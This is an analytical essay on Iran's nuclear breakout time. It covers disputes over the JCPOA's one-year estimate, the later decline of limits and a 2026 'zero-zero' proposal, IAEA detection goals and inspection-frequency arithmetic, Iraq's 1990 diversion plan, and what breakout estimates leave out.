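Shortly before the final agreement, the political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges* that the real breakout time would be three months. He accepted that the administration's assumptions led to about a year, but he disputed them. He thought Iran could build a bomb with half the material assumed, which would cut the time to six months. Iran could also convert a sixth of its nearly 20 percent enriched uranium from solid form back into gas, which would cut the time to four months. Reinstalling stored centrifuges, starting with the IR-2ms, would take off another month.

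Samore and Graham Allison answered Kuperman in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*, as did Richard Nephew, a former member of the American negotiating team, in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*. Kuperman's point about solid uranium depended on the wording of the final deal, which went largely against him. The 300 kg limit covered enriched uranium in all chemical forms. The deal exempted finished reactor fuel, including fuel made from the 20 percent material, but barred Iran for 15 years from running a plant to turn fuel back into gas.

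The disagreement over the size of a first bomb is harder to settle. Nephew expected Iran to use a full significant quantity, because a government that had risked an attack to get a bomb would want to be certain it worked. This is a reasonable prediction, but Kuperman replied that the rest of the world could not rule out a smaller bomb. That possibility matters more for a warning rule than what Iran would probably do.

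Both sides were partly right about the stored centrifuges. Nephew noted that Iran had installed just over 5,000 machines in the year to November 2012 and about 6,000 the year after, so it could not suddenly bring back 14,000. Even at that pace, Iran could have doubled its working centrifuges within the year. Kuperman was wrong that the American estimate ignored all reinstallation, because the estimate left out only the IR-2ms. The Institute for Science and International Security's estimate of seven to eight months includes them and seems the best supported for a determined effort.

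Kuperman wanted Iran to destroy the surplus centrifuges. Nephew thought this "would be the worst thing that we could do", because Iran would then demand a factory to make replacements, and a busy legal factory would make a secret one harder to spot. The drafters accepted a somewhat shorter breakout time from known plants in exchange for a better chance of detecting sneak-out.

Analysts also disagreed about how much work each IR-1 could do. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation had said in 2014 that the machines yielded "less than 2 SWUs" in practice. The Washington Institute took this to mean SWU measured by the mass of uranium hexafluoride, converted it to 1.3 SWU a year by the mass of uranium, and concluded that breakout might take seven or eight months. The ideal calculation above gives a similar result, because raising output from 1 to 1.3 SWU shortens breakout from 10.5 months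 to eight. Nephew defended the figure of 1 SWU by citing Iran's eight-year operating record. Iran had been trying to build a large stock of enriched uranium to bargain with, so it had little reason to run its machines below their true capacity.

An access dispute and the snapback of sanctions would together have taken about three months. Even a seven-month breakout time would have left about four months after that, but a three-month breakout time would have left almost none, so the disagreement over assumptions was also about whether the deal's design worked at all.

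### The planned decline after year ten

The deal's one-year breakout time was meant to be temporary. A confidential enrichment plan that Iran gave the IAEA contained the terms for the deal's later stages, and the Associated Press obtained the plan in 2016. *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), from the Institute for Science and International Security, reproduces the plan's sections and calculates how they would affect breakout time.

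The plan counted years from January 2016. From year 11 Iran would replace its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 machines, which would provide about 12,500 SWU a year by the end of year 13. One cascade of IR-6s would add 975 and one of IR-8s 1,092, for a total of 14,567, roughly three times the output of the 5,060 IR-1s. The Institute therefore divided the 12-month breakout time by three and got four months, two fewer than it had estimated a year earlier. It warned that this simple scaling might make the breakout time look too short, and several of the machines were still unproven.

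The 300 kg cap on uranium would have slowed the decline in breakout time until the end of year 15. Under the cap, Iran would have needed the equivalent of 65,000 IR-1 centrifuges to break out in four weeks, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*. After year 15, every physical limit on enrichment would have ended. The Belfer Center's guide reports that its contributors disagreed on whether breakout time would by then be two to three months or only a few weeks. Obama said it might shrink "almost down to zero" in the later years, while Kerry expected it to settle at "a month or two".

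Stephen Rademaker asked in *Testimony by Stephen Rademaker to the House Foreign Relations Committee* why a one-year breakout time, if it was so important in 2015, would stop being important 10 or 15 years later.

In a reply quoted in TheBlaze's *Obama* (2015), Obama asked: if breakout time lengthens for 15 years and then returns to its present level, "why is that a bad deal?" He argued that a future president would have the same options, including force, and would know much more about the programme. Monitoring of centrifuge production would last 20 years, and monitoring of uranium from the mine onwards would last 25. Kerry argued that rejecting the deal would bring about the conditions of year 15 "tomorrow".

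This is a good argument that the deal was better than none, but it doesn't show that the warning rule would still have held in year 13. By then, an access dispute and a 65-day sanctions process would have used up about three of the four months. The situation would have been even worse because snapback was due to expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption and just before breakout time would begin to fall. (European governments used it shortly before the expiry date.) Unless someone negotiated an extension, any later sanctions would have needed an ordinary vote, with the usual vetoes.

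### Why removing everything would now achieve less

The decline did not follow this schedule. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the next year, gaining experience with better centrifuges. By late 2021 the Biden administration had concluded that restoring the JCPOA would no longer give a breakout time of 12 months, according to a news report that Energy Bulletin republished. The Quincy Institute put the breakout time under a revived deal at six to nine months.

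In 2026 American and Iranian negotiators discussed a "zero-zero" deal, under which Iran would do no enrichment for a period and have no enriched uranium. *Coming Up Short*, the Substack post whose model of the JCPOA appeared in the previous section, estimates that this would give a breakout time of only six to seven months, even though it sounds much stricter than the JCPOA. Its author, Matthew Sharp, is a physicist now at MIT who was director for Iran nuclear issues on President Biden's National Security Council staff in 2021 and 2022, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *Dr. Matthew Sharp joins the Center for Nuclear Security Policy* (2026).

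In Sharp's JCPOA case, Iran installs two cascades of IR-1s a month, which adds 340 SWU a year of capacity each month. He now assumes six cascades a month, the pace Iran reached in 2025, with machines that each do about 6 SWU a year. That adds 6,120 SWU a year of capacity each month, 18 times as much. Within a month, Iran would have more capacity than all the centrifuges the JCPOA let it run.

The table shows how long Iran would need to make 1,000 kg of 3.67 percent uranium, Sharp's figure for the feed needed for one bomb. The first three rows follow his cases, and the last two use other installation rates in the same model.

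| Starting point | Capacity added each month | Time to make the feed |
|---|---|---|
| JCPOA limits, 2015 machines and pace | 340 SWU a year | 7 months |
| JCPOA limits, 2025 machines and pace | 6,120 SWU a year | Just over 3 months |
| Zero-zero, 2025 machines and pace | 6,120 SWU a year | 5 months |
| Zero-zero, 2025 machines at a third of the pace | 2,040 SWU a year | 8 months |
| Zero-zero, 2015 machines and pace | 340 SWU a year | 19 months |

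Sharp's totals, which include enriching the feed to 90 percent and arranging the machines to do it, are four to five months under the old limits and six to seven under zero-zero. The right comparison for the six to seven months is the nine months his model gives for the original JCPOA before he allows for rearranging the cascades, so the loss is smaller than the official "year" suggests. The last row shows the source of the loss, since a zero-zero deal in 2015 would have kept Iran more than a year and a half from a bomb's worth of uranium.

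The estimate depends heavily on Iran having the centrifuges to install, as Sharp acknowledges. Iran may have reached its 2025 pace by using up stored machines. Air strikes have damaged its factories, raw materials may be short, and the IAEA largely lost sight of centrifuge manufacturing in 2021. At a third of the pace, the feed alone takes eight months. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank hostile to the JCPOA, estimates that the strikes lengthened the time Iran needs to build a crude nuclear device without foreign help from about six months to as much as two and a half years. That figure includes weaponisation, so it isn't directly comparable to Sharp's. Sharp would reply to such optimism that a government needs to be very sure what Iran has left before basing an agreement on it.

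In *Can Trump Get a New Nuclear Deal With Iran?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Sharp and Nate Swanson conclude that a new deal would have to make up the lost time through verification, because negotiators can't demand fewer than zero centrifuges. The deal would need detailed procedures for establishing what Iran still has and for catching covert work. In his post, Sharp also suggests destroying any stored centrifuges and restoring inspection of the factories, which would directly reduce how fast Iran could install centrifuges.

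They would also have inspectors look for weaponisation, which the JCPOA treated as secondary. Lawyers, Guns and Money's *Negotiating On Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2026) objects that this may be impossible. Weapons work is outside the IAEA's remit, and nuclear-armed states are unlikely to share the secrets that inspectors would need to recognise it. The UN had to create a special body for Iraq in the 1990s that included scientists from weapons laboratories.

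No such agreement is in place. The two governments reached a preliminary deal in June 2026 that began 60 days of negotiations (Tabatabai, 2026, *The United States and Iran Reach a Deal but Agree to Little*), but by the end of July the Washington think tank JINSA (2026) was calling it "now-defunct". If a later deal achieved zero-zero and copied the JCPOA's procedures, an access dispute followed by snapback would leave three to four of Sharp's six to seven months, provided inspectors noticed the violation on the first day.

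## How quickly can inspectors notice a violation?

Inspectors seldom notice a violation on the day it begins. At a declared plant, the delay depends mainly on how often they visit and how long they take to analyse what they find, while at a secret plant it depends on whether anyone knows where to look.

### The IAEA's deadlines

The standard safeguards agreement under the NPT aims for "timely detection" if a state diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material, meaning that it takes the material for weapons or for unknown purposes. The agreement doesn't define "timely", but a group of technical advisers proposed numbers in 1977, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005). The IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

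The numbers are based on conversion time, the agency's estimate of how long a state needs to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. If inspectors take longer than that to notice a diversion, the parts may already exist, so the agency's rule was that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time.

The IAEA makes pessimistic assumptions about how well the state has prepared. For the estimates in its current Safeguards Glossary, it assumes that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested the processes, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The estimates don't include the time needed to move the material and assemble the device.

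The table gives the conversion times from the current Glossary, and the detection goals from an earlier edition that Cochran quotes.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal | Goal minus conversion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month | 20–23 days |
| The same, as compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | 9–23 days |
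| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | 0–2 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year | 0–9 months |

Iran's 60 percent stock, which it kept as gas for its centrifuges, belongs in the second row.

### Are the goals too slow?

Cochran, a physicist then at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, objected to the gap in the last column. None of the goals is shorter than the conversion time it is meant to beat, and the one-month goal is longer than even the longest conversion estimate for the materials it covers. He thought the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal was realistic, because he calculated that Los Alamos had made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He therefore found a goal of one month "puzzling". He added that inspections were less frequent than the goals implied, because the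 agency was short of resources and member states resisted.

Cochran argued that even if tighter goals led inspectors to notice a diversion within ten days, the IAEA's staff would not have time to write a report for its Board of Governors, and the Board would not have time to take the matter to the Security Council. He concluded that states without nuclear weapons should not have enrichment plants, large reprocessing plants, or a bomb's worth of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In terms of the design rule, he wanted to lengthen the violator's path because faster detection could not save enough time.

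The one-year detection goal for low-enriched uranium looks weakest when compared with breakout estimates for Iran. In autumn 2013, Iran was enriching uranium only to levels below 20 percent, so the one-year goal applied. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated Iran's breakout time then at 1.0 to 1.6 months.

The IAEA's documents contain two possible answers to this criticism. One is deterrence, since a government planning a diversion can't be sure it will finish on schedule and may still be punished if it is detected late. This works only if other governments can be expected to punish a state that may already have a bomb.

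Inspectors also look at the whole state, as well as at each stock of material. The one-month goal assumes that a state has hidden plants ready to convert any material it diverts. Since the 1990s, the IAEA has tried to check whether such plants exist. It works out how each state could plausibly obtain enough metal for a bomb, and plans its inspections to detect steps along those routes. If it concludes that a state has no undeclared material or activities, it can accept slower detection there, because the state would still have to build the missing plants. It first drew this conclusion in 1999.

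That reasoning is sound for a state with nothing to hide but less reassuring for one that has hidden its preparations well, because the agency could relax its checks by mistake. The US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that inspectors may be able to prove a violation but can never definitively prove compliance.

### How often inspectors need to visit

Suppose inspectors visit a plant at a fixed interval, I, and then need time, A, to analyse their measurements and rule out mistakes. If a violation starts just after they leave, they won't return for the whole interval, though the average wait is I/2 for violations that start at random moments.

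worst-case detection time = I + A

average detection time = I/2 + A

A violator who knows the timetable will start just after a visit, so a designer should plan for the worst case.

When Cochran was writing, inspectors visited centrifuge plants about once a month. A single advanced cascade fed with uranium already enriched to 60 percent would need about three weeks for a breakout. The table applies the formulas to a three-week breakout, with analysis times chosen for illustration.

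| Method | I | A | Average detection time | Worst-case detection time | Warning time in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly visits | 30 days | 7 days | 22 days | 37 days | None, 16 days too late |
| Weekly visits | 7 days | 7 days | 10.5 days | 14 days | 7 days |
| Daily visits | 1 day | 7 days | 7.5 days | 8 days | 13 days |
| Daily visits, quick analysis | 1 day | 1 day | 1.5 days | 2 days | 19 days |
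| Continuous monitor | None | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day | 20 days |

A continuous monitor measures the enrichment of the gas in a plant's pipes and can send the result to inspectors electronically. Someone still has to check that an alarm isn't a fault, so A doesn't fall to zero. The JCPOA provided for electronic enrichment monitoring and for daily access to Natanz.

Once inspectors visit daily, most of the remaining delay comes from analysis. Better software, including AI, might shorten it. A dispute over access would lengthen the delay. The JCPOA allowed 24 days to settle such a dispute, which is longer than a three-week breakout.

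Replacing monthly visits with a monitor lets inspectors notice a violation 36 days sooner in the worst case, whatever the breakout time. If breakout takes a year, warning time rises from 328 days to 364, which hardly matters. If it takes three weeks, governments get some warning in that worst case instead of none. By February 2025, Iran's estimated breakout time was less than a week, so even a perfect monitor would have given governments only a few days of warning.

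Inspectors can also come at unpredictable times. Suppose their visits are completely random but average one every 30 days. The chance that no visit occurs within t days is then e^(−t/30). If analysis takes seven days, inspectors have to arrive in the first 14 days to catch a three-week breakout before it finishes. The chance of that is 37 percent, or 86 percent if visits average one a week. The average wait for a random visit is 30 days, twice as long as with a fixed monthly timetable, but the violator has no safe time to start. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller as saying that inspections inside centrifuge halls included an element of surprise for this reason.

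A violator would also find it hard to clean up between visits. Since 1995 inspectors have collected particles from surfaces near the centrifuges that, when analyzed, can show that a plant has made highly enriched uranium. Sampling makes inspectors more likely to uncover the violation at their next visit, but they don't arrive any sooner because of it.

All of this assumes that inspectors can get in. In Iran, they have lacked access to most sites since June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). A state that shuts out inspectors or disconnects a monitor alerts everyone immediately, though it may have reasons other than hiding a violation.

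### Iraq's race against the next inspection

In 1990, Iraq planned to exploit the gap between inspections. It invaded Kuwait in early August, and in mid-August its leaders ordered scientists to make a bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. They wanted it within six months, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997). The fuel, which France and the Soviet Union had supplied for research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, was already highly enriched. Iraq had been trying to enrich its own uranium since the early 1980s, but its enrichment plants were still far from producing enough for a bomb.

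The IAEA inspected Tuwaitha twice a year, according to Thome (1992), a former safeguards official who worked on the later inspections in Iraq. *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, a secondary account from the Middle East Policy Council, reports that Iraqi officials later admitted planning to divert the fuel after the routine inspection of November 1990. Iraq aimed to have a weapon by April 1991, a target also reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq's Rush to Get Nuclear Bomb for Gulf War Disclosed* (1995). On a six-month timetable, inspectors would have returned in about May.

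Iraqi scientists had considered the timing of inspections before. According to the Arms Control Association, they estimated how much plutonium the Osiraq reactor, which Israel bombed in 1981, could have made in secret. Their estimates depended partly on how often IAEA inspectors and French staff visited.

Two visits a year fell well short of the goal of detecting a diversion of unused highly enriched uranium within one month. This may be because the goal applies to diverting a full significant quantity. Iraq's unused fuel contained about 12.6 kg of uranium-235, half that amount, according to figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. Iraq therefore also needed the irradiated fuel, which is radioactive and harder to process.

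| Date | Event or estimate |
|---|---|
| Mid-August 1990 | Iraq's leaders order the diversion |
| November 1990 | Routine inspection, with the fuel still in place |
| January 1991 | Extraction equipment is ready, and coalition bombing begins |
| April 1991 | Iraq's target for a finished weapon |
| About May 1991 | Next inspection, on a six-month timetable |
| Summer to end of 1991 | Albright's earliest likely dates for a nuclear device |
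| End of 1992 | Iraqi scientists' own earliest date for assembling one |

The plan was behind schedule well before the bombing. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had expected to process one fuel element a day, so the work would have taken almost six months from January. They also wanted to enrich part of the uranium further in a new cascade of 50 centrifuges, but the embargo imposed after the invasion cut off essential parts. The IAEA found no evidence of practical progress on that cascade, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Iraq had not finished designing the weapon either.

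If everything had worked, Iraq could have recovered about 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for one low-yield device by the end of 1991, according to an IAEA estimate quoted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation.

If Iraq had kept to its intended schedule, inspectors would have returned a month after the bomb was ready. More realistically, they would have found fuel missing while Iraq was still building the bomb. They would have had one to three months of warning if Iraq had finished in the summer of 1991, and about 19 months if the Iraqi scientists' estimate was right. Twice-yearly visits might have given enough warning, but only because Iraq was slower than it had planned to be.

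Inspectors could not have discovered the plan by counting the fuel in November, because Iraq was preparing to process the fuel but had not yet touched it. The IAEA's detection goals are measured from the moment a state takes the material, and by then much of the work may already be complete. There was also little earlier activity to find. In *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996), the IAEA judged that the evidence fitted a crash programme devised in August or September 1990, quite separate from Iraq's long-term effort.

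Coalition aircraft destroyed the equipment at Tuwaitha before Iraq had extracted any uranium, although the coalition did not know about the plan. Inspectors learned of the plan only after Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995, five years after the order. Iraq's reactor fuel had already left the country in 1991 and 1994, according to an Iraqi statement circulated by the IAEA.

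### Why secret sites break the arithmetic

Inspectors did at least visit the place where the reactor fuel was kept. According to the Middle East Policy Council, they had never entered many of the other buildings at Tuwaitha, and learned of them from aerial photographs after the war. Iraqi escorts had led them along routes that avoided the secret work.

A secret site has no inspection interval to put into the formula. Iraq formally decided to enrich uranium in secret in late 1981, and inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, so the detection time was almost ten years. It took that long even though the programme employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, according to Davis and Kay in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*.

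Late detection can still leave enough warning. A sneak-out that takes 12 years leaves two years of warning if others discover it after ten. Davis and Kay report that one of Iraq's enrichment methods had brought it within 18 to 30 months of having enough material for a bomb, and Albright later thought further delays of a year or two were likely. But nobody could have relied on getting that warning, since the discovery followed a war that began for a different reason.

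For a secret site, a designer can at best estimate the chance of finding it in time. Suppose a secret programme takes four years, others have a 20 percent chance of discovering it in any given year, and governments need six months to respond. The chance of discovering it in time, within the first three and a half years, is 1 − 0.8^3.5, or 54 percent. If the programme takes only two years, the chance falls to 28 percent. A faster programme leaves less time to respond and is less likely to be discovered at all.

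Centrifuges make sneak-out easier because they need little space or power. Miller estimated that a plant that could make 25 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium a year would occupy about 500 square metres, slightly more than a basketball court. Such a plant also leaks very little uranium into the air, so environmental sampling over a wide area may not detect the plant.

A state can shorten the last stage by enriching declared fuel at a secret plant. By Cochran's figures, making a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium takes 5,422 SWU from natural uranium but only 894 from ordinary reactor fuel, which is low-enriched uranium, if the state leaves 2 percent uranium-235 in the tails. A secret plant providing 5,000 SWU a year would need about 13 months starting from natural uranium and 65 days starting from reactor fuel. If the state builds the plant before taking the fuel, inspectors at the declared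 site have no violation to detect until the final 65 days. The goal for low-enriched uranium is detection within a year, so inspectors could meet it and still be ten months too late. Checking the fuel monthly, with a week for analysis, would leave four weeks of warning.

After Iraq, the IAEA sought more ways to notice the earlier stages. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement with a model text from 1997, requires states that adopt it to report more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines, and gives inspectors access to more places. This raises the chance of discovering a violation in any given year, but it can't guarantee discovery within a set time.

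Resolving a case may still take a long time after inspectors find a suspicious site. In 2002, the IAEA began investigating allegations of secret nuclear work in Iran, but its Board did not refer the case to the Security Council until February 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that making sure a state has no secret plants is probably more important than further refining checks at declared ones. It added that declared plants still need good inspection, because a state that could easily take material from them would have less reason to build secret ones.

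## What does a breakout estimate leave out?

A breakout estimate covers one bomb's worth of material, made at plants that outsiders know about, by a state that has decided to go ahead. Critics object that the state still has to turn the material into a weapon, and that it may want several weapons, prefer a secret plant, or never decide to build a bomb.

### The work after the material

A state with enough highly enriched uranium gas still has to turn it into metal, shape the metal and assemble it with the other parts of the weapon. The Arms Control Association notes that the state can develop those parts separately beforehand. For a missile warhead, it also has to make the device small and light enough for the missile to carry.

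Estimates of how long this would take Iran differ partly because they have different end points. In *Going for the Bomb*, Albright estimates that a crash programme could produce a crude device, unsuitable for a ballistic missile, in six months or less. He estimates that building a full production complex and producing the first missile warhead would take about two years. The table compares his figures with official ones. The Congressional Research Service reports the 2015 and 2023 estimates, and the Arms Control Association reports the leaked Israeli one. The last two in the table come from a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026).

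| Estimate | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 2015 | Everything except the material | 1 year |
| Israeli assessment, June 2020 | A bomb | About 2 years |
| General Mark Milley, March 2023 | A weapon | "Several months" |
| Albright, crash programme | Material and a crude device | 6 months or less |
| Albright, full programme | Material, a missile warhead and the means to make more | 2 years |
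| US intelligence, before June 2025 | Material and a bomb | 3–6 months |
| US intelligence, after June 2025 | Material and a bomb | 9–12 months |

The 2015 estimate assumed that Iran would work on the weapon while it was still enriching uranium. In that case:

time to a weapon = the longer of (breakout time, preparatory work) + final steps

Only the final steps of weaponisation need the fissile material, so the earlier ones can be done during breakout. Under the JCPOA, breakout and weaponisation would each have taken about a year, and American officials expected a weapon after about one year, not two. Leaving out weaponisation therefore made little difference to the estimate. By 2022, breakout time had fallen to as little as a week, but a State Department official still put weaponisation at about a year. The breakout estimate now left out nearly all the time Iran needed to build a weapon.

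Governments can use that extra time only if they know the work is going on. In one of Albright's scenarios, Iran does the preparatory work in secret and takes uranium from its declared stock only in the last two months. Inspectors would probably notice the missing uranium, but if intelligence agencies had missed the earlier work, governments would have less than two months to respond.

Analysts also disagree about how long the final steps take. A January 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* argued from China's experience that Iran could finish a bomb three to five weeks after it had the material. In *Response to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on Iran’s short timeline*, Albright and Burkhard (2025) replied that this estimate assumed Iran already had every other part ready, which they said no serious student of the programme believed. They thought Iran would need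 at least twice as long as the article claimed, even if it had worked undetected for four months.

Suppose enrichment takes one week and inspectors need three weeks to notice. By the article's figures, governments would then have one to three weeks of warning before the device is finished. If the final steps take twice as long, they would have four to eight weeks. Albright and Burkhard consider their longer period more than enough for a devastating Israeli military response. Neither range would be long enough for the JCPOA's snapback procedure, which took about 65 days.

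Some evidence suggests that outsiders can detect weapons work. Brewer (2026) reports in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* that around March 2024 American and Israeli intelligence noticed Iranian scientists doing computer modelling and metallurgical research relevant to a bomb. By July, American agencies had dropped their standing statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. But they still didn't think Iran had decided to build one, so the warning was ambiguous. Israel also had unusually good intelligence on Iran, and Brewer cautions that governments may not have the same advantage elsewhere. A cautious designer would make the rule work without relying on weaponisation time, even though it may help.

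### Would a nuclear test be a better finish line?

Hymans and Gratias (2013), in *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold*, argue that a state should count as nuclear-armed when it tests a bomb rather than when it has a significant quantity of material. They compare two "red lines" for military action against Iran. President Obama's was an Iranian nuclear weapon. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's was the capability to make one, which Israeli officials defined as 240 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent. At that point, Iran would still have needed one to two months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb.

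Their case for the test rests mainly on history. Of the ten states that have had nuclear weapons (including South Africa, which gave them up), they think only Israel almost certainly deployed bombs without testing one. A test shows the state's own leaders that the design works and makes the threat credible to others. Japan has separated enough plutonium for thousands of bombs but has built none.

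Judging a state by its fissile material can also give a false picture of what it has achieved. In the early 1990s, American officials concluded that North Korea had one or two nuclear weapons because they thought it had enough plutonium to make them. North Korea's first test, in 2006, fizzled. Hymans and Gratias think North Korea had been bluffing successfully for years, helped by Washington's focus on the material.

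Those who prefer the earlier line reply that the material is the last stage outsiders can reliably track. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, asked how anyone could tell that a state at the threshold had not assembled a weapon. "I don't actually know how you would verify that," he said. He was more confident that American intelligence would spot preparations for a full-scale test.

South Africa shows the limits of that kind of warning. In 1977, American and Soviet intelligence discovered that the country was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert, before it had produced any highly enriched uranium. Both governments pressed it to stop, but it went on to build a handful of weapons (Levite and Dalton 2026, *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*).

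Hymans and Gratias's criterion, a successful nuclear test, is a good way to judge whether a state has joined the nuclear-armed countries, but it is a poor endpoint for a warning rule. By then, the state has a working design and may have more material in reserve, and a government that waits for the explosion has no warning time left.

### One bomb or several?

Even if breakout is measured by material alone, one bomb's worth is an odd amount to choose. Gary Gambill made this objection for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, in February 2015. A state with a single bomb would have to use it in a test to convince others that it had a working weapon. Two would be enough only if the test worked, and Gambill thought even three would be a gamble for Iran. He called the official figure "nominal" breakout time, as opposed to "effective" breakout time, which would run until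 Iran had enough material to be reasonably sure of a usable weapon.

The Arms Control Association similarly argues that one untested bomb has little value as a deterrent. Making material for several bombs takes longer and gives others more chance to detect and stop the effort.

The table applies the ideal formula to one, three and five bombs, assuming 27.8 kg of 90 percent uranium per bomb and no setup time. The second row adds 340 stored IR-1 centrifuges a month, the pace used earlier for the JCPOA. The last row assumes tails of 5 percent and uses Iran's position in February 2025, when it had 275 kg of 60 percent uranium and ten cascades of IR-6 centrifuges at Fordow.

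| Starting point | One bomb | Three bombs | Five bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCPOA limits, no centrifuges added | 10.5 months | 36 months | 61 months |
| JCPOA limits, 340 IR-1s added each month | 8 months | 21 months | 30 months |
| 5,060 IR-1s and plenty of 3.67% uranium | 2.6 months | 7.8 months | 13 months |
| Fordow, February 2025 | 4 days | 11 days | 18 days |

Under the JCPOA limits, three bombs take more than three times as long as one because the permitted stock of enriched uranium helps only with the first. Gambill's objection was therefore strong when he made it. If Iran would not have revealed itself with fewer than three bombs, the deal being negotiated offered much more than a year of breakout time. Ten years later, five bombs would have taken only two weeks longer than one, too little to help any government that needs months to respond.

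There is also a reason to keep the stricter finish line. Albright points out that in a crisis, Iran's leaders might think any nuclear weapon was better than none and accept a higher risk that it would fail. A government considering an attack would have to take even one untested bomb seriously, so its options may narrow well before the other state has the arsenal it wants.

### Would a state use its declared plants?

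Gambill thought Iran was unlikely to attempt a breakout at Natanz, which was too exposed to air strikes, and expected it to use Fordow, which is inside a mountain. The critical period would then be the time Iran needed to move centrifuges into Fordow and start them, because after that they could run in relative safety. He thought governments would be reluctant to start a war over the movement of equipment. He had a point about that, but he probably overestimated how well the mountain would protect the plant. American strikes in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Fordow and Iran's other known enrichment plants.

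He also described a "creepout", in which Iran would keep its centrifuges running but stop sending surplus enriched uranium abroad, blaming delays or technical faults. With the JCPOA's 5,060 IR-1s, three months of this would have cut the ideal breakout time from 10.5 months to 7.5, a month for each month of stalling, because the centrifuges would already have been doing work that a bomb requires. Inspectors could see the stock growing past its limit, but governments would have to decide whether a late shipment justified a response.

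The more familiar objection is that the one-year figure did not cover secret plants. But the JCPOA also slowed that route by removing most of the low-enriched uranium Iran could have fed into such a plant.

Enriching at declared plants also became more attractive as breakout time shrank. A state that needs a year has good reason to hide the work from inspectors, but one that needs a week might finish before anyone can stop it. Albright's scenarios from shortly before the 2025 strikes mostly have Iran using its declared plants for this reason, though he thought the risk of a secret plant was growing.

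### Capability and intention

Levite and Dalton classify states by intention as well as capability. They use "latency" for a capability that builds up through civilian or other military work, without a plan for a bomb, and "hedging" for a deliberate effort to have the option of building one without acting on it. They define a threshold state as an advanced hedger that could have a nuclear device roughly three to six months after deciding to build one.

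One account holds that a threshold state needs progress in five areas: fissile material, weaponisation, delivery vehicles, military arrangements for handling the weapons, and a political strategy for using its position. Breakout time measures only progress on fissile material, so two states with the same breakout time could be months or years apart in the other four areas.

A state can also stay near the threshold for a long time. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, but Levite and Dalton think it did not decide to manufacture weapons until the late 1980s or early 1990s. Breakout time would have been a poor predictor of when India would decide.

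The Arms Control Association objects that breakout time makes a bomb look inevitable and suggests a technical solution to a political decision. By June 2020, Iran's breakout time had fallen from about 12 months to between three and six, but its decision about whether to build a bomb had not changed. Iran had told inspectors about each breach in advance, and the State Department found no sign of weapons work. Iran seemed to be using the breaches to press for relief from sanctions.

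Negotiators knew that the decision to build a bomb was political. Einhorn, a former State Department official, wrote in a 2014 Brookings paper that an agreement should make the path to a bomb look "too detectable, too lengthy, and too risky" to Iran's leaders. A speaker at a 2014 Brookings event said that Iran could rebuild its programme even if it dismantled everything, so an agreement could only deter Iran from using that ability.

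It would also be risky to rely on judgments of intention instead. In April and May 2024, after Iran and Israel attacked each other directly, Iranian officials openly threatened to build a bomb if Israel went further. Brewer finds that such threats had largely stopped by the autumn, when Iran was in greater danger. Anyone judging by the officials' statements would have thought the risk was falling, while Iran continued to enlarge its uranium stock and do research that could help with a weapon.

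Iran's leaders misjudged their own position too. In January 2024, the head of its atomic energy organisation said that Iran had already achieved deterrence without a bomb. The United States held back for a while, partly because it feared that pressure would lead Iran to expand the programme. But Brewer concludes that Iran's growing capability eventually helped bring on the 2025 attack. He writes that uncertainty about a state's intentions "could seem like a distinction without a difference" to governments watching it get so close to a weapon.

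### How the number can mislead

In spring 2025, American agencies thought Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in less than a week, but would need three to six months to have the bomb. Mistaking the first figure for the second would understate the time to a bomb by a factor of at least twelve. The Arms Control Association had warned in 2020 that this confusion could be used to justify a military strike, by suggesting that governments must act before a state has enough material for a bomb. It added that an attack would only delay Iran's programme and might persuade its leaders that they needed a bomb.

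Gambill argued that the same confusion helped the other side of the debate. If the public believed Iran was eight weeks from a nuclear weapon, almost any agreement would look like an improvement. He accused the Obama administration of benefiting from that belief.

A longer estimate can also be falsely reassuring. After the June 2025 strikes, American agencies judged that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, and they had not changed that estimate by May 2026. That is close to the JCPOA's one year, but under that deal inspectors had daily access to Natanz, and after the strikes they could no longer verify where Iran's 60 percent uranium was. If other countries took eight months to discover a new effort, they would have one to four months of warning.

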